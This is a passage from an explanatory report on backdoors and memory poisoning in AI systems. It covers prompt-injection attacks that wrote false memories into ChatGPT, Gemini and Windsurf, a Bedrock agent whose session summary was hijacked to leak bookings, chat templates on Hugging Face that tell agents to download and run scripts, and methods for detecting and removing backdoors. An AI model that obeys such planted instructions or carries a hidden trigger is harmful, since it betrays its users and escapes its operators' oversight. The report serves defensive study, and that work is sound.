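Adding $p$ to $o$ is a prompt injection if $p$ contains instructions. The update $U$ writes $p$ or its effects into the memory, which is data poisoning in the broad sense. The retrieval $\rho$ then makes the effect depend on the user's request, and this dependence gives the system a backdoor. The terms describe different steps of one attack, with "prompt injection" referring to how the false entry got in and "backdoor" to the condition of the system afterwards.

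"Delayed prompt injection" is also too narrow a name, because an agent may save a false login address from a document that contains no instruction. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. A defender who thinks of the attack purely as prompt injection will monitor new inputs but may forget what is already in the memory store, while one who associates backdoors with training may waste effort on the model's weights.

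A typical poisoned memory entry is therefore best described as an inference-time backdoor in the agent's memory, often planted by prompt injection. This description applies only when the false entry influences a limited set of requests that the attacker had in mind.

### A test for where the rule lies

A simple experiment can replace some of this argument about names: keep the trigger, remove the suspected material and see whether the behaviour stops. Let $S$ be the suspected material and $F_{-S}$ the same system with $S$ removed or replaced by a clean version. The experiment compares

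$$\Pr\left[F(x\oplus t)=y^*\right]\qquad\text{with}\qquad\Pr\left[F_{-S}(x\oplus t)=y^*\right].$$

If the left-hand probability is high and the right-hand probability is close to the probability for an unattacked system, $S$ contains the trigger rule or a necessary part of it. Running the system again with $S$ in place but without the trigger shows whether the behaviour depends on the trigger.

In Fogel and colleagues' experiment with wrong answers, the trigger phrase sharply reduced accuracy with the altered template but not with the original one, so the rule was in the template.

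The table applies the test to six attacks. Gu and colleagues measured the figures for BadNets, and the other answers follow from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Material to remove | Does the behaviour stop? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | The weights, in exchange for honestly trained ones | Mostly: from 90.3% of stickered stop signs to at most 18.7% | Training-time backdoor |
| Adversarial patch | None, since nobody planted anything | No | Not a backdoor |
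| BadChain | The poisoned examples in the prompt | Yes | Inference-time backdoor |
| AgentPoison | The planted entries | Yes, if the measure is the attacker's chosen action | Inference-time backdoor |
| PoisonedRAG | The planted texts | Yes | Targeted poisoning, without a separate trigger |
| False memory recalled by topic | The entry and any copies | Yes | Inference-time backdoor, if other topics are unaffected |

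The adversarial patch shows that the choice of $S$ matters. If an investigator replaced the weights with newly trained ones, the patch might stop working because its designer had fitted it to the old model. The test would then point to the weights even though they were clean. The investigator can avoid this mistake by retraining on the same data without the suspected examples and comparing the result with several models trained on all of the data. If the patch fails about equally often on both kinds of model, the suspected examples did not cause it to work.

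AgentPoison raises a similar problem. Its trigger depends on how a particular encoder embeds text, so swapping the encoder might also stop the attack, even though the attacker never altered the encoder. Removing the language model would certainly stop it. The test therefore only makes sense for material that an outsider could have supplied. It also needs a specific outcome. The question-answering agent made many mistakes even with nothing planted, so it would still give wrong answers after the planted entries were removed.

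PoisonedRAG shows that an attack can pass the test without being a backdoor. Removing the planted texts should remove the false answer, so the cause lies in the store. But the attack affects only a particular question the attacker chose in advance. One could call the question itself the trigger, but then every false statement in a database would count as a backdoor. Phantom's planted document, by contrast, affects the answer to any question that contains the chosen name, including questions the attacker never thought of.

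### When the test gives no clear answer

The behaviour may become rarer without stopping. In one of Fogel and colleagues' tests, an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B sometimes used the attacker's tool even without the altered template or the trigger, so restoring the template would roughly halve the rate. An investigator who tried each version five times could easily miss a real difference or see a false one.

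Some attacks split the rule between two places. One attack on programming assistants, for example, needs both a tampered retriever and insecure code in the store. Removing either one stops the attack, so the test correctly identifies both as parts of the backdoor. But it doesn't classify the backdoor as training-time or inference-time, because the backdoor is partly each.

Copies cause the opposite error. If an agent has already followed a false memory and recorded what it did, deleting the original entry may change little, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the memory was not to blame. The investigator has to remove every entry that derives from the false one, which is difficult if the memory system rewrites or merges entries.

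The hardest case arises when memories become training data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an agent on its own stored interactions, so that it gets better at the tasks its users give it. If the interactions include enough examples of the agent following a false memory, the weights may learn the rule as well. The same rule then exists in two places:

| | False entry still in memory | False entry deleted |
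|---|---|---|
| Weights from before the fine-tuning | Behaviour continues | Behaviour stops |
| Weights from after the fine-tuning | Behaviour continues | Behaviour continues |

An investigator who deletes just the memory entry, or restores just the old weights, sees no change and wrongly concludes that the part they removed was not responsible. Only removing both together would reveal the mistake. The attack started as an inference-time backdoor and became a training-time one as well, without further action by the attacker. Under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, it would count as poisoning only once the fine-tuning began.

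This becomes more likely as more of the training examples contain the rule. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a reliable backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A single false memory would be only one example, but an agent that follows it every day and stores a record each time could produce enough within a few months.

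## Which of these attacks have been seen outside the laboratory?

Companies have tried to write to the memories of commercial assistants, and someone has published models with a backdoor in the chat template. There appears to be no confirmed case of a harmful backdoor in the weights of a widely used model.

Reports of "real-world" attacks mix three grades of evidence: demonstrations by researchers on real products, discoveries that outsiders have tried an attack, and mere claims that an attack happened or did harm. Dash and colleagues, for example, list "real-world incidents" involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. The Gemini and Bedrock cases are demonstrations by researchers. The source for the Azure case describes attempts by outsiders, but these targeted several companies' assistants.

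### Demonstrations on commercial assistants

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told OpenAI in May 2024 that outside material could write to ChatGPT's new memory. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes: a connected Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from the web page, but it did so a few times when the page also contained an instruction to create an image. Rehberger could add dozens of false memories at once. ChatGPT showed a notice whenever its memory changed, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

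Rehberger then used the same weakness to plant spyware, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A malicious web page made ChatGPT's macOS app save an instruction to its memory. In every later conversation, the app loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server, and the image's address contained what the user had typed. OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web application. It fixed the macOS app in September 2024, three months after he submitted the full demonstration. The fix stopped the leak, but a web page could still plant memories.

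This spyware was a lasting prompt injection rather than a backdoor, because it acted in every conversation. An attacker could presumably have used the same route to store an instruction that takes effect only when a certain topic comes up.

Google's Gemini generally refused to use its memory tool while it was reading an untrusted document. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a way round this. Hidden text in a document about Albert Einstein made Gemini add to its summary the condition that it should save certain facts about the user if the user's next reply was a common word such as "yes". The summary ended by offering to tell the user more. When Rehberger accepted, Gemini treated the reply as his own request and recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. The waiting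 command in Dash and colleagues' experiments works the same way. In Rehberger's attack, the trigger controls when the agent writes the memory, and a separate condition may control when the memory takes effect.

Google received the report in December 2024 and rated the risk low in both likelihood and impact. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual user could still be significant. The demonstration can't settle the disagreement because it shows that the attack is possible but not how often users would fall for it.

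He later found a similar weakness in the programming agent Windsurf, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*. The agent saved memories automatically, so an attacker could plant one through source code or a comment on a software project. Some competing agents only suggest memories and let the user decide whether to save them.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a platform that businesses use to build their own agents. The team had built the agent, a travel assistant, for the test, and it had no customers. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the system added the summary to the agent's instructions for later sessions.

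The attack targeted this summary. The victim gave the assistant a link to a malicious page, which contained text formatted to look as if the conversation had ended and new instructions for the summariser had begun. The assistant's reply looked normal, because the text was aimed at a later step. When the victim booked a trip some days later, the assistant made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server.

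Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts but left Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks switched off. Amazon said that turning it on is effective, and Unit 42 agreed that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this particular attack. The demonstration is therefore little evidence of how vulnerable a well-configured agent would be.

### Companies that write to assistants' memories

The best evidence of use outside the laboratory comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products.

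The links are usually behind a button that offers to summarise a web page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. It is harder to recognise as untrusted because it reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. Website owners can add such buttons with free software, which its makers promote as a way to get AI to cite a site more often.

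Some of these prompts are attempts to plant an inference-time backdoor. One asks the assistant to treat a blog as the main source on cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations, so a question about money would be the trigger. Others ask it to trust a website in general, which is too broad to count as a trigger.

Microsoft counted prompts, but did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed. It notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occur. Its stories of a bankrupt business and an unsafe children's game are hypothetical. Microsoft probably missed many attempts, because most of the buttons are on websites and it was looking at email.

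Other accounts overstated the finding. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts. It also states that the attacks lead to biased recommendations, but Microsoft presented this only as a risk.

Criminals seem to use memory poisoning rarely so far. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers are still the main people demonstrating it and that attackers don't yet use it broadly.

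The security firm Forever Security claims to have found a related attack on a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The downloads folder contained a file of the kind that programming agents read for instructions, with instructions to install malware and send out login tokens. The firm reproduced the attack with two popular agents and says it stopped the original before any meaningful damage, but it didn't know how the file had got there. This is one company's account, and the file seems to have had no trigger apart from an agent starting work in that folder.

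### Malicious models on public hubs

Hugging Face hosts more than three million public model repositories, and some of them contain malware. Much of this malware is ordinary code that runs when someone loads the model, rather than a learned response to a trigger in the input.

Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reports on fake copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys. The security firm JFrog traced it to an AI agent, which had run the malware on its own machine and published its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

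Software that loads models usually asks for permission before it runs code from a repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three flaws in Diffusers, a library downloaded about seven million times a month, that let a repository's code run without permission. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026, and the article mentions no attack that used them.

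#### A chat-template backdoor in public use

In November 2026, attacks using altered chat templates moved from research into public use. Düzgün (2026) scanned every public repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Both accounts had altered the chat template, but only one had added a trigger.

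That account published three copies of a small model advertised as free of safety restrictions. When the user's message contains a phrase that begins many everyday questions, the template inserts a fake system instruction that directs any agent that can run commands to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had tested this kind of inference-time backdoor, but this trigger is much less stealthy than theirs because almost anyone who tried the model would set it off.

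The other account hid a Windows program at the end of two model files, where software for running models never reads. Four days after creating its repositories, it replaced the templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracts the hidden program, which steals passwords and gives the attacker control of the computer. The attack has no trigger and is malware that uses the model to deceive its user.

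The word "victims" in Düzgün's title goes beyond the evidence. The five models had 2,428 downloads between them, and Düzgün concedes that the number of people affected may be lower. The three models with the trigger account for only 482 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Downloading or loading the files does no harm unless someone pastes the command into their computer or gives an agent permission to run it, and neither account of the case identifies anyone who did.

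The German news site KIberblick checked part of the story in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) and reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But a file identical to one of the files in them was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a backdoored file from one site doesn't remove copies that are hosted elsewhere or that people have already downloaded.

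### Has anyone found a learned trigger in a widely used model?

The public record of backdoors in the weights consists of demonstrations. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), an early and influential paper by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, showed how an outsider could tamper with training data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains had expired. Anyone who bought one could change what later users of the dataset downloaded. For about $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million images. The paper also showed that someone could edit Wikipedia just before it saved a copy for download, so that the edit stayed in the copy even if an editor soon reversed it.

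Since then, estimates of how much poison an attacker needs have fallen. The 0.01% comes to about 40,000 images, while Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor in a language model, though comparing images with text is loose. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each file lets users detect later changes, but not an attacker's text that was already there when the dataset was first collected.

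Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, planted a backdoor in a finished open model by training it on ten poisoned examples, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The model then wrote code with a serious security flaw. The work took her about an hour and cost less than $100.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor without any training by rewriting seven normally almost inactive neurons in an 8-billion-parameter agent model. The agent then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger and in none of the ordinary runs. Microsoft, where the researchers work, has not seen anyone use this technique in an attack, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

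### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

How reassuring this silence is depends on how likely someone would be to notice such a backdoor. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering any reports, that a widely used model contains a harmful backdoor. Let $d$ be the probability that someone would have found and reported it by now. If there are no false reports, then

$$\Pr(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{no report})=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

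Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 10%. If people find and report nine in ten backdoors, the absence of reports lowers the probability to about 1%. If they find and report one in twenty, it falls only to about 9.5%.

$d$ is probably low, because ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, and when it does appear, the result may look like a normal mistake. A programmer who receives insecure code from a model, for example, has little reason to suspect an attacker.

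Outsiders also can't inspect the weights of most commercial models. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner, but it needs access to the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, according to The Hacker News.

Researchers can inspect open models, but there are very many. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from those of the original models, so a difference in weights doesn't prove that anyone added a backdoor.

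False alarms make it harder to search for backdoored models. Zeng and colleagues' automated defences flagged 91.4% of the models the researchers had tampered with, but also 9.7% of clean ones. At that rate, a scan of 9,000 clean models would produce about 870 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one.

Learned triggers may also go unreported because few attackers bother to plant them. Someone who wants to steal passwords can upload a malicious program or alter a template, and both are easier than planting a reliable trigger in the weights. The known cases fit this explanation, but they would also fit if attackers had planted learned triggers that nobody had found. Templates are readable text, and Düzgün's scan checked 572,184 of them, but nobody appears to have searched the weights of public models on a similar scale.

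## How well can a backdoor in the weights be found and removed?

Defenders can find many of the backdoors that researchers usually plant, but no method finds every kind, and nobody can guarantee that a repaired model is free of them. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. A defender's options depend on whether they have the training data, the finished model or only access to the running system. Every method assumes something about how backdoors work, and an attacker can plant one that violates the assumption.

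### Searching the training data

A developer who has trained a model on untrusted data can look for the poisoned examples, remove them and train again. A small trigger is easier to spot inside the trained network than among the ordinary differences between images, because the network has learned to amplify any feature that predicts the label.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this assumption. The developer trains a network on all the data and then takes the examples with one label. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for example $x_i$, and let $\bar R$ be the average of these lists. The filter finds the direction $v$ in which the lists vary most and gives each example the score

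$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If the poisoned examples form a distant group, $v$ points roughly towards them and they get the highest scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples, does the same for each of the remaining labels and retrains the model from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. In their main tests, the attack's success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before filtering. After filtering and retraining, it was within 1 percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

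The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number from every class. If the guess is 250, the filter discards 3,750 images from the ten classes to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

The filter also has a mathematical guarantee, but its conditions are harder to meet when there is less poison. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned examples have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The filter can then separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. The guarantee therefore requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ at 5% poison and about $35\sigma$ at 0.5%.

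*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign correctly from that sign's own features, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign plus the sticker that acts as the trigger. The method records the activity of the last hidden layer for every training example, compresses it to a few dimensions and divides each class into two clusters. In tests on digits, road signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

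The algorithm also splits clean classes in two, so the developer needs a further check. Clean classes tended to split into clusters of similar size, whereas a poisoned class split into a large cluster and a small one. The developer can also retrain the model without the suspicious cluster and see how the new model classifies the images in it. If it classifies most of the images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they were poisoned.

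Both methods fail when the network represents poisoned and clean examples similarly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering has this problem with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Clean-label attacks that keep the trigger out of the training images are even harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was given the class to examine and allowed to flag 135 images. It flagged no poisoned images in most of the tests and almost half of them in the best one.

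Pretraining text for language models has no class labels to sort by, so neither method carries over to it directly.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Someone who has only the finished model can search for an input change that behaves like a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, assumes that the same small change makes a backdoored model assign any input to the attacker's class.

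The linear classifier with the yellow-square trigger shows why the shortcut is small. A stop sign scored $-3$, and the trigger feature had a weight of 6. If each ordinary feature can add at most 0.5 to the score, a defender who leaves the trigger feature unchanged has to change at least seven others to make the score positive. Changing the trigger feature alone raises the score to $+3$.

For a deep network, the defender takes some clean images $x$ and solves the following problem for each class $y$ in turn:

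$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x \mathcal L\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta\big),\,y\Big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The mask $m$ specifies which pixels to replace, and $\Delta$ contains their new values. The loss $\mathcal L$ is small when the model assigns all the altered images to class $y$, and the last term penalises large masks. The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes the model classify every image as $y$.

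Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the smallest patches that make it choose nine of them cover 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 91 and 97 pixels. The patch for the tenth covers 9. The median is 79 pixels, and the median distance from it is 9 pixels, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13.3 for normally distributed data. The tenth class is 5.2 standard deviations below the median, while no other class is more than 1.4 away. Neural Cleanse flags a class that is more than 2 below, so it flags the tenth. The recovered patch is also a working trigger, or close to one, so the defender can paste it on correctly labelled images and retrain the model to ignore it.

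This test needs enough clean classes to establish what is normal. It can miss a blended trigger that covers the whole image, because the smallest patch for the backdoored class may then be large too. If the trigger is different for every image, there is no single patch to find. If the trigger works only on stop signs, there may be no small patch that sends every other sign to the attacker's class.

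### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Language models are much harder to search for backdoors. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token triggers, and the payload can be any text instead of one of ten labels. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that shortens the search by getting the model to produce candidate triggers.

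Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists three signs of a backdoor. The most useful is that backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. When given only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, they often wrote out complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

Another sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. A trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request.

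The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger phrase, because inexact versions often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger.

The scanner first collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings and picks out strings that recur in them. It then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

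$$L(x)=\frac1{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big].$$

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the rest of the prompt gives little attention to the candidate, the entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ when the model's output probabilities become unusually concentrated, and the divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

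Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. They had poisoned 45 of the 47 themselves, using versions of the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The payload was a fixed hostile sentence in 41 models and insecure code in six.

| Model | Fixed sentence: found | Insecure code: found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | – |
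| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. But a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13, so the test is too small to show that false alarms are rare enough for scanning thousands of models.

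The 41 models behind the 88% figure also all had the same trigger and the same payload, so they are less varied than their number might suggest. The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the payload, but the final check needs a measure suited to it. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws.

The paper reports higher detection rates for its scanner than for two rivals, BAIT and ICLScan. For the 12 Llama models, the rates were 83% for its scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. The lead over BAIT is uncertain because 77% of 12 is not a whole number of models, and the paper doesn't explain the figure.

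The scanner needs the model's files, and Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it to find fixed trigger phrases learned through supervised fine-tuning. A trigger such as the length of a conversation or an angry tone has no phrase to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for leaks in a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers did not run the full scanner or use its special prompts, so the result is evidence against relying on random samples rather than against the scanner as a whole.

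In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to find triggers with a meaning. They assumed that the defender knows the payload and wants to find which circumstances cause it. Their methods recovered the trigger in models with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

Finding a trigger that is a fixed phrase may not require running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Both models in this test have fewer than 400 million parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

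An attacker who knows what a scanner measures can train the model to weaken that signal, so detection rates for ordinary backdoors overstate how well the scanner would do against such an attacker.

### Removing the backdoor

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without finding its trigger. Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, assumes that the backdoor occupies neurons that clean inputs barely activate, like the sticker-detecting neurons in the road-sign classifier.

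The defender runs the network on trusted clean data and deletes the neurons that stay inactive, stopping when accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Fine-tuning on clean data then recovers some of the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues object that the method lowers accuracy and needs trusted data, which may be expensive to collect. It also can't remove a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance if both depend on the same neurons.

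Fine-tuning without pruning is unreliable, because clean training erodes some backdoors much more than others.

A defender who deletes the parts of a model that respond most clearly to a trigger may leave the backdoor working. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. Many features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off some features in the residual stream, the signal that each layer adds to and passes on, did stop it.

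### Watching the running system

Users of a commercial model often see only its inputs and outputs. The operator can also monitor these, even without knowing where the model came from. Both aim to catch the backdoor when it activates.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, assume that a trigger determines the output whatever else the image contains. Their method blends each incoming image with several others and measures how much the predictions vary. If a share $p_c$ of the blended copies ends up in class $c$, the entropy is

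$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c.$$

Suppose the system blends a stop sign with each of eight other pictures, and the model's predictions for the blends are spread evenly over four classes. The entropy is then 2 bits. If the sign has the yellow sticker and the model classifies all eight blends as speed limits, the entropy is 0, and the system rejects the image.

STRIP fails if blending destroys the trigger, or if the trigger works only in certain images. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports a small test with 20 images from one class. The entropies were very similar with and without the trigger, and STRIP flagged none of the images.

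Running a large language model several times for every request would be slow. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs only one run and the probability of each token the model writes. The check assumes that a backdoored model has memorised its payload. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the same malicious text and training goes through the data three times, the model is trained on that text 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. It should then assign extremely high probabilities to the payload's tokens, while an ordinary answer contains points where several continuations are plausible.

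ConfGuard stops the output when the model gives more than ten consecutive tokens a probability above 99% each. Wang and colleagues tested it with five kinds of trigger on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report that it caught nearly 100% of triggered outputs and stopped very few clean ones in the vast majority of cases.

The method suits the main tests because their payload was a fixed command. Insecure code or a hostile opinion is worded differently each time, and a wrong number may be too short to reach the limit. Less poison could also weaken the sign the method looks for. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models very easily recite a text they have seen 359 times. Souly and colleagues needed as few as 50 poisoned examples in their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over three passes, that would be only 150 repetitions, even if every payload were identical.

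### What years of blind testing showed

Researchers who test their own detector usually also choose the backdoors it is tested on. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, gave these tasks to different groups. From 2020, teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme covered image classifiers, language models and reinforcement-learning systems, and a second phase from 2022 added backdoor removal.

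In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues compare two main strategies. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had reference models, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction took far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially on larger models. Khilar's success with small models fits this pattern.

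Detectors didn't transfer well between kinds of model. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of new work for each kind.

The testers also found triggers in models that nobody had attacked. A classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and someone can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A scanner that reconstructs triggers may report these "natural trojans", although they are not backdoors in the sense used here because no attacker chose them. They can also escape methods that look for traces of poisoning. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering could not distinguish clean image sets from those that included images with such triggers, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

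Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved scientific problem. The methods in the programme reduced the threat, but a defender could not be sure that nothing remained. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for such models. Microsoft's scanner, which appeared less than two weeks after the report, shows that searching for fixed phrases can be feasible, but it does not address abstract triggers.

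### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat every practical detector. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

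Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\Big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\Big|\approx 0,$$

where $D$ outputs 1 when it judges the classifier to be clean. What the test may examine makes a large difference.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can hide a backdoor in any classifier by adding a component that checks whether part of the application is a valid digital signature. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same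 assumption. But someone who opened the classifier might notice the signature checker, since it isn't disguised in this construction.

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The firm runs the correct training procedure on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Telling them from truly random numbers would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can work out the key.

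Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent cannot change it. Anyone who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that it had not changed.

These proofs apply only when the attacker builds the network or controls its random numbers, which someone who posts poisoned documents on the web can't do. Modern networks also go on to train the weights that start out random, and nobody has proved that the hidden pattern would survive that training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. They think backdoors from poisoned data are probably detectable, and cite the spectral filter as a reason.

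Kaneko (2026) gives a more formal argument about poisoned data in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the attacker's rule enters the model only through the labels of training examples, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

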